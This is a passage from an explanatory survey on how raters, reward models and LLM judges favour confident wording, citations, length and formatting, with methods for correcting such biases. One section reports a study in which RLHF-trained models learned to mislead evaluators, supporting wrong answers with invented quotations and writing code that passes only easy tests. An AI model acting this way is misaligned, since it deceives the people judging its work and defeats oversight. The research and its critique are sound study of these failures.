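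Raters could favour confident answers because they like expressions of certainty or dislike those of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of phrase in four datasets used to train a reward model. Phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of the texts that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to those with either kind of phrase.

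These differences are small and do not show that the hedge caused the rejection, but they match the results of Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where cautious answers received the lowest quality scores and assertive ones scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones. Reward models seem to have a similar bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contains a hedge.

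A plain statement can sound certain without claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

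*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests had no hedge, while only 2.1% used overtly assertive wording. Arena voters who favor confident answers may therefore mostly be favoring answers without hedges.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people learn when to trust this wording. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Each version of the game had 25 new participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to filter out careless players.

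| How the AI used confident and hedged wording | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |
| Sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |

The percentages show how often participants made the right decision. In a third version, where the wording always matched the facts, they decided correctly in 97% of rounds. Participants recovered quickly from an AI that had been too cautious, but not from one that had been too confident, even after its wording had become reliable. While the AI was too confident, they had also begun to rely on its hedged answers more often, although all of those answers were wrong.

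In the early rounds, participants accepted 81% of the overconfident AI's confident answers, though only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues say this shows that participants relied on the AI too much. But accepting an answer with a 66% chance of being correct gains an average of 0.32 points (0.66 − 0.34), while looking it up gains nothing, so a player with no other information should have accepted all of them. Participants' lasting confusion about what the wording meant is better evidence of harm.

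### Citations as a sign of reliability

Links to sources can also make an answer seem trustworthy. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web and cite the pages they find. Their arena, a separate tab on Chatbot Arena, collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model much as LMSYS had added length and formatting. The coefficient was 0.209 for citations and 0.334 for length. If they standardised the features as LMSYS did, an answer one standard deviation ahead on citations would have had a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent.

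More citations could mean better evidence, so the researchers also tested whether the cited pages supported the answers. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims, read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

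Voters therefore seem to have rewarded citations that did not support the claims about as much as those that did. The researchers read some of the irrelevant cases and found sources only loosely related to the claim, and claims that differed subtly from their source. A voter would have to open the page and read it closely to notice such problems.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also include more information. For the same total number of citations, links to technical sites and community platforms were associated with winning, and links to Wikipedia with losing. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia pages were often too broad or out of date for the question, so voters may have responded partly to the quality of the sources.

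Trusting citations is reasonable if models cite only pages that support their answers, but not once developers train models on votes and the models learn that any citation helps win them. An experiment could test how much links affect votes by showing different voters the same answer with accurate links, irrelevant links or no links.

### Training models to be persuasive

If raters trust confident answers too readily, training on their choices could make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, the only model in their experiment they identified as trained with RLHF. Raters judged its answers more assertive than those of Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways and two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

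*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF training. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. People then had three minutes to decide whether each reading answer was right and ten minutes to decide whether each program was, and they earned more for correct decisions.

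The researchers tried three training signals. The first came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages, and the second from one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The third, for programming, rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest tests, because people checking code usually wrote only a few simple tests. In each case, training made people approve the model's work more often but barely improved its accuracy.

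| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All decisions that were wrong, before | All decisions that were wrong, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training on judgements of arguments, the reading model misled people so often that their accuracy fell below chance. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about scientific publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures. The evaluator agreed and cited the figures as a reason. People used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained, so less effort does not explain the change.

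In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results. They found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic. For example, about 35% of the programming prompts were cut short before the model received them. They argue that a model that could not learn to be right would naturally learn to be persuasive instead.

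Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with arena votes. When they used a newer starting model and made small corrections, the model no longer exploited the reward, but it also learned little that was useful. After they also fixed the main bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they stress that they do not reject the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

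The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on arena votes produces misleading models. But well-argued wrong answers still fooled most evaluators who had only a few minutes to check, regardless of how the models had learned to write them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found similar overconfidence among people judging whether claims were true. With no help, they had little confidence in their judgements, but with AI explanations or retrieved text, their average confidence was above 60% even when they were wrong.

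### When a confident answer deserves to win

A preference for confident answers can be reasonable. Hedging can waste a reader's time, and if a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, readers can't tell which ones to check. When a model has good grounds for a correct answer, a plain statement is more useful than a hesitant one. In Zhou and colleagues' game, people who looked up a correct answer because of a needless hedge missed the point they would have gained by relying on it.

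Hedging is also some evidence that an answer is wrong, so voters may be right to mark down hedged answers. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But the difference helps little, because most wrong answers are unhedged, as most correct ones are. Given one correct answer and one wrong one, a voter judging by hedging alone would pick the correct one only about 56% of the time.

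Well-placed hedges help people far more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner and could accept or reject its contributions. When researchers who knew the right answers placed hedges only on wrong contributions, acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%. The gap between the two rates doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points.

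The AI's own uncertainty was a poorer guide. It placed 29 hedges on wrong contributions and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the wrong contributions it hedged and by about 18 on correct contributions overall. Neither change was statistically clear, and together they don't suggest that people became better at telling correct contributions from wrong ones, so it would be understandable if people disliked hedges like these.

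People can also dislike hedges that help them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a model answered search questions, sometimes with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure". The hedges made people's own final answers more accurate, but lowered their confidence in the model and their willingness to act on its answers. If confidence in the model influences votes, hedged answers could lose votes in an arena even when they lead people to better answers.

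### What a test has to measure

Confidence is justified if answers worded with the same degree of certainty are usually right. A single correct answer cannot show this, because the model may have guessed. A test therefore needs many answers whose correctness someone has checked independently of the raters.

Steyvers and colleagues use two measures for this. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. They sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

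ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 65 right. Readers take "I'm sure" to mean a 90% chance of being right, "I'm fairly sure" to mean 65%, and "I'm not sure" to mean 40%.

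| Assistant | Wording | ECE | AUC (ties count half) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | "Sure" on 50 answers (45 right), "not sure" on 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.77 |
| B | "Sure" on all 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | "Fairly sure" on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only A helps readers decide which answers to check. B is as accurate as A and sounds more confident. If voters penalise hedges, B could still beat A in an arena because A hedges half its answers, including 20 correct ones.

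Steyvers and colleagues found a similar loss of information when models explained their answers to readers. They used the probability a model assigned to its answer as its internal confidence, which had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60.

In a further experiment, the researchers had the models express low, medium or high confidence, and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, because most participants knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. A test of whether hedging helps should therefore let people look things up, as they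 can in ordinary use.

Researchers could measure how tone affects votes by writing a correct and a false answer to each question, each in a confident and a hedged version, and randomly choosing which versions each voter compares. The most informative comparison would be between a correct but hedged answer and a false but confident one. If the false answer wins more often in this pairing than when both answers are hedged, confident wording is making voters less accurate.

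Even such a result would not show that trusting confident wording is unreasonable in ordinary use, where hedged answers are wrong more often than others. The researchers would also need to measure how often answers with each kind of wording are correct in the models people use, and whether voters adjust when those rates change. They could then show voters the facts and ask them to choose again. Voters who still prefer the confident version of a correct answer have a reason to value it, while those who abandon a confident false answer would be rejecting the influence of its tone.

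## Length and formatting in reward models and LLM judges

Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer a model writes during training, so they use a reward model or an LLM judge. These substitutes can favour style more strongly than people do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, for example, reward models tended to score the wordier version of an answer higher, while people tended to prefer the shorter one.

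### How a modest preference becomes a strong one

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 56% of the time. A reward model has to predict their choices from the text, and length is one of the easiest properties to detect. If the model could use only length, it would learn to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. That difference is small, but it applies to every pair, so the model would always rank the longer answer first, even though raters chose the shorter one 44% of the time.

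Reward models also respond to content, so length matters most when the answers don't differ more clearly in other ways. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that its reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs. When they were confident, they usually favored the longer answer, whether or not it had won in the training data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, observed the same shortcut in reward models trained on pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users' votes showed which answer was better. Early in training, the models picked the better answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so the models had also learned something besides length. With more data, accuracy rose on the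 pairs where the shorter answer was better and held steady on the rest.

In RLHF, neither the reward model's score nor the penalty for drifting from the original model indicates when an answer is long enough. If raters compared only answers of 100 to 200 words, the reward model has no examples showing that 600 words is too many. Its score may keep rising with length past 200 words, which would train the language model to write longer answers.

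### Using length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues measured each step of this process in three datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. RLCD contains no human choices, because its creators prompted a language model to write a better and a worse reply to each message. All the experiments used versions of Llama-7B, which is small and old by today's standards.

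| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer in the dataset | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
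| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers calculated how much of the gain in score occurred at equal length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from moving to longer bands, though this estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training fell in the same band. With a stronger penalty for drift, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain at equal length rose to 15%. Most of the gain came with longer answers in both cases, but that doesn't prove the extra words were worthless.

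Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Models trained with this reward beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a real reward model. The differences of one or two points in win rate are well within chance, given 500 test prompts per dataset.

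This result suggests that the reward models had learned little about good answers, but it does not show that length alone won the comparisons. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model from ordinary RLHF. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the length-only model had to become more descriptive to earn its reward. The judges were simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, and they may also have favoured length.

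Removing the imbalance from the training data had mixed results. When the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the WebGPT reward model lost its correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. On Stack, balancing worked well, and the resulting language model's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Shorter answers can therefore win when the data contain a pattern other than length that is easy enough to learn.

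### When the plainer answer is correct

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour style over correctness. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most prompts, so a reward model cannot succeed on those by picking the answer from the stronger model. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. For chat, the correct versions average 40, 351 and 423 tokens respectively.

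Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "normal" score is the average accuracy on the three in which the styles match. The "easy" score covers the three in which the correct answer has the richer style, and the "hard" score covers the three in which the incorrect answer does. A reward model that relied only on content would have similar scores on all three sets.

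| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did worse than random guessing on the hard pairs. On hard mathematics pairs, it chose the correct answer only 28.4% of the time. A different reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a closing phrase to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

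SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, has the opposite problem. It did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Its hard score is the best in the table, but the 12-point gap between its hard and easy scores suggests that it is biased towards plain answers. A high hard score alone therefore does not show that a reward model ignores style.

The benchmark also judges reward models by correctness rather than by what people choose. Raters who do not check facts might pick many of the same wrong answers, and a low hard score would then reflect how closely the reward model had copied their choices.

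### Newer reward models

Recent results are hard to compare with those from 2024. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *BiasReducer* that a small model from Skywork's second generation chose correctly in 60.0% of RM-Bench's hard pairs. But they also report 58.3% for a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model that scored 45.1% in the original study, so they probably calculated the score differently. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the official method gives the four subject areas equal weight, although some have far more prompts than others.

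Liu, Miao and colleagues also built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter's choice conflicted with style. The new Skywork model agreed with the voter in only 22.9% of these pairs, and five reward models averaged 32.8%. Some disagreement is reasonable, because careless votes are probably more common among choices that go against the usual pattern. But careless votes alone should not pull agreement below 50%, so the reward models seem to rely on style where voters did not.

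Other new reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had one wrong answer and two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose version of about 477. An older reward model from OpenAssistant could not tell the correct answer from the wrong one when they were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several recent models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

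### When a better reward model looks no better

Developers often test reward models by how well they predict human choices. If people favour style when they choose, a reward model that relies less on style can appear to have stayed the same or got worse.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data, the models steadily improved at spotting planted errors, and the largest improved at recognising correct answers in mathematics and code. The models did not improve at predicting the preferences of Chatbot Arena voters, trained expert raters or GPT-4.

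To find out whether style was responsible, the researchers combined the reward model's score with the style features that Chatbot Arena uses:

R = αD + βZ

D is the difference between the two answers' reward scores, and Z contains their style differences. A regression chooses α and β so that R predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. This adds the style preference that the reward model lacks, so that the model is not penalized for its absence. An arena's style control instead removes the effect of style from the judges' choices.

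Adjusting for style made little difference to how well the models predicted the experts' choices, but a large difference for arena votes and GPT-4's choices. The difference grew with more training data and larger models, as the reward models' own scores became less dependent on style. With the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one, so a developer who looked only at the unadjusted arena result would have missed some of the progress.

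Wang and colleagues attribute the experts' stability to strict quality control. That is plausible, but the experts also judged different prompts and answers than the arena voters did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of careful rating. Style does not explain everything either, because more training data did not improve the models' predictions of these choices even after the adjustment for style. The researchers leave the reason open.

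### Correcting an LLM judge for length

AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, asks a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its designers at first didn't correct for GPT-4's preference for longer answers, because people showed a similar preference in the data they had examined, but they changed their minds when developers began to exploit it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easy this was by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

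Their correction predicts the judge's choices with a regression of three terms:

P(model wins) = σ(model strength + φ × tanh(length difference / SD) + instruction difficulty)

The tanh function levels off, so a gap of 2,000 words counts for little more than one of 1,000. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

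Correcting for length can create a new way to game the score. If a developer cuts short every answer except the best ones, the regression may attribute the losses to shortness and discount them. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers then limited how much the length term could explain, which reduced the gain but still left a win rate of 12.2%.

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the length correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a *p*-value of 0.07. But this argument is partly circular, because the arena's voters also favoured long answers and it had not yet introduced style control. They call the arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features.

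Removing the effect of length can bring a judge closer to voters who prefer long answers if the judge gave length more weight than they did. Suppose the judge gives length a weight of 3 and voters give it a weight of 1. Removing length leaves the judge one unit from the voters instead of two, even though it now gives length less weight than they do. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than arena voters did. It cannot show that zero is the right weight, or that the voters' weight is justified.

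### Length as a carrier of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly respond to what the extra words contain. The version published in 2025 keeps their central idea, which is to divide an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which the researchers estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how much information the answer adds beyond the question. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

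To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers in different ways and judge them against its ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated answers won less than half the time. Answers full of unrelated details also lost, although their entropy was similar to that of ordinary answers. When GPT-4 wrote to a requested length, its win rate rose from 20.7% at about 146 words to 71.2% at about 708, then fell to 67.0% at about 913. The researchers suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

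These results fit the human experiments in which people disliked padding, while arena voters usually chose longer answers. But the equation is an assumption, and the researchers do not measure desirability separately. When an answer has high entropy and still loses, they attribute the loss to low desirability, so it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. Entropy also does not distinguish true information from false, so a judge that rewards information mass could favor an answer with ten invented facts.

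Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work on language models to compare the same kinds of answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. The table shows how often each kind won.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 with length control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

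Here the length correction made the judge agree less with people. Hu and colleagues treat this as a flaw, but length control is meant to estimate preferences as if the answers were equally long, and these people saw answers of different lengths. The disagreement matters if the extra length was useful, because length control, like style control, removes credit for useful length too.

Their alternative is to compare each answer with a reference of similar length, chosen from five sets of GPT-4 answers written to different word limits. People and the LLM judge then agreed to within about one percentage point. Matching also gives another estimate of how much of the gain from preference training comes from length. For three sizes of the Tülu 2 model, preference training raised win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against the matched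 ones. Most of the gain remained, unlike in the WebGPT experiment, though that experiment used a different judge and training method.

### Editing a reward model's final layer

BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, corrects a reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and its final layer gives each number a weight, *w*, and adds up the results to get a score:

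r = w · h + b

The method changes only *w*. For length, it works as follows:

1. The researchers train a small network to find a signal for length within *h*. They use natural differences in word count, and rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. Part of the network absorbs side effects common to all the rewrites, so that they do not count as length.
2. They calculate the direction, *C*, in which *h* tends to change as the length signal rises, and remove some of the weight along it:

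   w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With λ = 1, moving along *C* no longer changes the score. The researchers choose the λ that changes scores the most without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on held-out human preferences. They repeat this for other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the reward scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies one edit or combines several.

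The table shows the accuracy of five reward models before and after the version with several edits.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, before | RM-Bench hard, after | Arena conflict, before | Arena conflict, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork V2 1.7B | 60.0% | 66.9% | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM 3B | 48.9% | 54.1% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 55.4% | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 63.9% | 50.7% | 69.6% |
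| GRM 8B | 50.9% | 63.9% | 34.1% | about 45% |
| Average | 52.5% | 60.8% | 32.8% | 50.8% |

The better of two retraining methods gained only 4.2 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and 4.8 on the arena test. The researchers also used the edited Mistral model to train two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers as less verbose, less sycophantic and similar in quality.

The edit can remove more than length. For example, a reward model might have only two internal numbers, one for words, with a weight of 1, and one for relevant facts, with a weight of 3. If longer answers in the training data contain more facts, the two numbers rise together and *C* is (1, 1). The full edit then changes the weights from (1, 3) to (−1, 1).

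| Change to an answer | Score change before the edit | Score change after the edit |
|---|---:|---:|
| One unit of padding | +1 | −1 |
| One unit of facts in the same number of words | +3 | +1 |
| One unit of facts and one of extra words | +4 | 0 |

The edited model no longer rewards padding, but it also doesn't reward a longer answer for containing more information. The limit on lost accuracy should prevent edits this drastic, but the method can still remove some useful information along with length.

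RM-Bench's hard pairs and the arena conflicts cannot detect this kind of damage, because the plainer answer is the right choice in both, and a reward model that always chose it would score perfectly. Corrections therefore also need testing on pairs in which the longer or more formatted answer is better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) ran such a test on earlier length corrections and found that they consistently raised RM-Bench's hard score and lowered its easy score.

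BiasReducer's choice of edits has a similar weakness. It searches for the features that most affect the scores without using data on which answers people preferred, so it cannot distinguish a bias from a preference that people share.

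## What raters favour in seven preference datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven datasets in which raters chose between two answers. The groups of raters judged different answers under different instructions, so comparing them helps distinguish a widely shared preference from the habit of a single crowd. Raters in most of the datasets tended to favour structured answers, but the groups differed on informal language and on how firmly a model should state an opinion.

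The researchers concentrate on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | Models from many companies |
| PRISM | Paid participants from many countries | 21 models, each answering independently |
| Community Alignment | Annotators | One model, told to write four answers with "diverse values" |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Early Anthropic models |
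| Reddit | Forum users, through upvotes | Comments by other users |

The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which is largely about harmful requests, and Tulu 3, a training mixture in which language models made most of the choices. The researchers kept only English conversations and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

### Finding features without choosing them in advance

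Style control adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count. Movva and colleagues' method looks for the features in the data.

A text-embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other describes how two answers differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. This restriction pushes the network towards differences that recur across many pairs. A feature's value, *z*, is positive if answer A shows more of it and negative if answer B does.

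A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses the description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with *z*. About 20 of the 32 features pass in a typical dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are approximate.

Finally, a regression for each feature estimates how it relates to the raters' choices:

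P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so β describes the feature's association with winning at equal length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how often an answer wins when it shows more of the feature minus how often it wins when its rival shows more. On LMArena, Markdown headings, lists and bold text raise the win rate by 19 percentage points. Because the order of the answers is random, the more formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time and the plainer one about 40.5%.

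LMSYS's coefficients from 2024 imply a much smaller advantage for formatting. Going from one standard deviation behind on lists, headers and bold text to one ahead would raise the win rate by about 4 points. LMSYS adjusted for model strength but Movva and colleagues did not, so their 19 points include any advantage that comes from better models formatting more. The two analyses also cover different votes and questions.

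A few features predict arena votes almost as well as a reward model does. On LMArena, they predict choices with an AUC of 0.700, where 0.5 is guessing, and a reward model trained on the same data reaches 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the features reach only 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features miss most of what those raters responded to.

### Formatting outside the arena

Movva and colleagues conclude that answering the question directly and using structured formatting instead of prose both predict preferences consistently across datasets. Their detailed results support the claim about formatting more strongly for some datasets than for others.

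| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Tulu 3 | No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Prose without numbered lists or unrelated instructions | −12 | 7% |
| PRISM | One general response without lists or steps | +5 | 16% |

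The features found in HH-RLHF do not include formatting, perhaps because the older models in that dataset rarely used it. PRISM's result slightly favours answers without steps, though these may differ in content as well as layout. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured formatting in PRISM directly and found a small advantage. Each standard deviation increase in the use of lists and headings added 1.93 points on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for length, other features and the model that wrote the answer.

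Community Alignment shows the strongest preference for lists, and part of the dataset includes annotators' written explanations of their choices. One annotator preferred a cycling itinerary because the list made the route easier to read and understand. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active for the pair of answers being compared, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random. These annotators were often aware of the differences the method found, although people can name a reason that did not decide their choice.

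The researchers estimated a separate coefficient for each annotator's response to prose. The mean was −0.37, indicating an average preference for lists over paragraphs, and the standard deviation was 0.42. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, about 18% of annotators have a positive one and prefer paragraphs. Preferences between the two also varied with age, gender and education.

### Firm answers and informal ones

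Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points in PRISM. The difference in topics may explain this apparent conflict. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and they favoured a neutral tone. They still disfavoured evasive answers, as expressing uncertainty instead of answering lowered the win rate by 10 points and refusing to give an opinion lowered it by 14.

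None of these features measures hedged wording alone. "Expresses uncertainty/deflects" covers both an honest "I'm not sure" and a reply that dodges the question, so raters may have been penalising the failure to answer, as they did with refusals in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. LMArena's 21-point penalty for "cautious, noncommittal framing" has the same problem. A PKU-SafeRLHF feature that contrasts tentative language with direct, assertive statements comes closer to isolating hedging, and it changed the win rate by only +3 points.

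The groups had opposite preferences on informality. Slang and informal language raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral tone without profanity raised it by 14 points in HH-RLHF and a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 in PRISM. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, which PRISM participants disliked more than any other feature in the comparison.

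The setting may explain much of this. Reddit voters are often onlookers who enjoy a joke under someone else's question, while a person asking a chatbot about religion may want a serious answer. Whatever the reason, PRISM's participants would probably have liked the cheerful style of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick less than Chatbot Arena's voters did.

Refusals had the largest effect on LMArena, lowering the win rate by 31 points. In many of the clearest cases, the losing model had declined a request for sexual or violent material and the winner had written it. When the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 strongest examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Style control also raised Claude and lowered Llama. Refusals are usually short and plain, so some of the apparent penalty for plain answers on LMArena may be a penalty for refusing.

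### Length in the different datasets

Movva and colleagues hold length constant but do not report how strongly it predicts choices in each dataset. Some of their features still describe it:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate at equal word count (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| LMArena | Terse response | +5 |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose, detailed response | +2 |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
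| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Reddit | Long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Brief reply without explanation | −28 |
| Tulu 3 | Short, minimal response | −34 |

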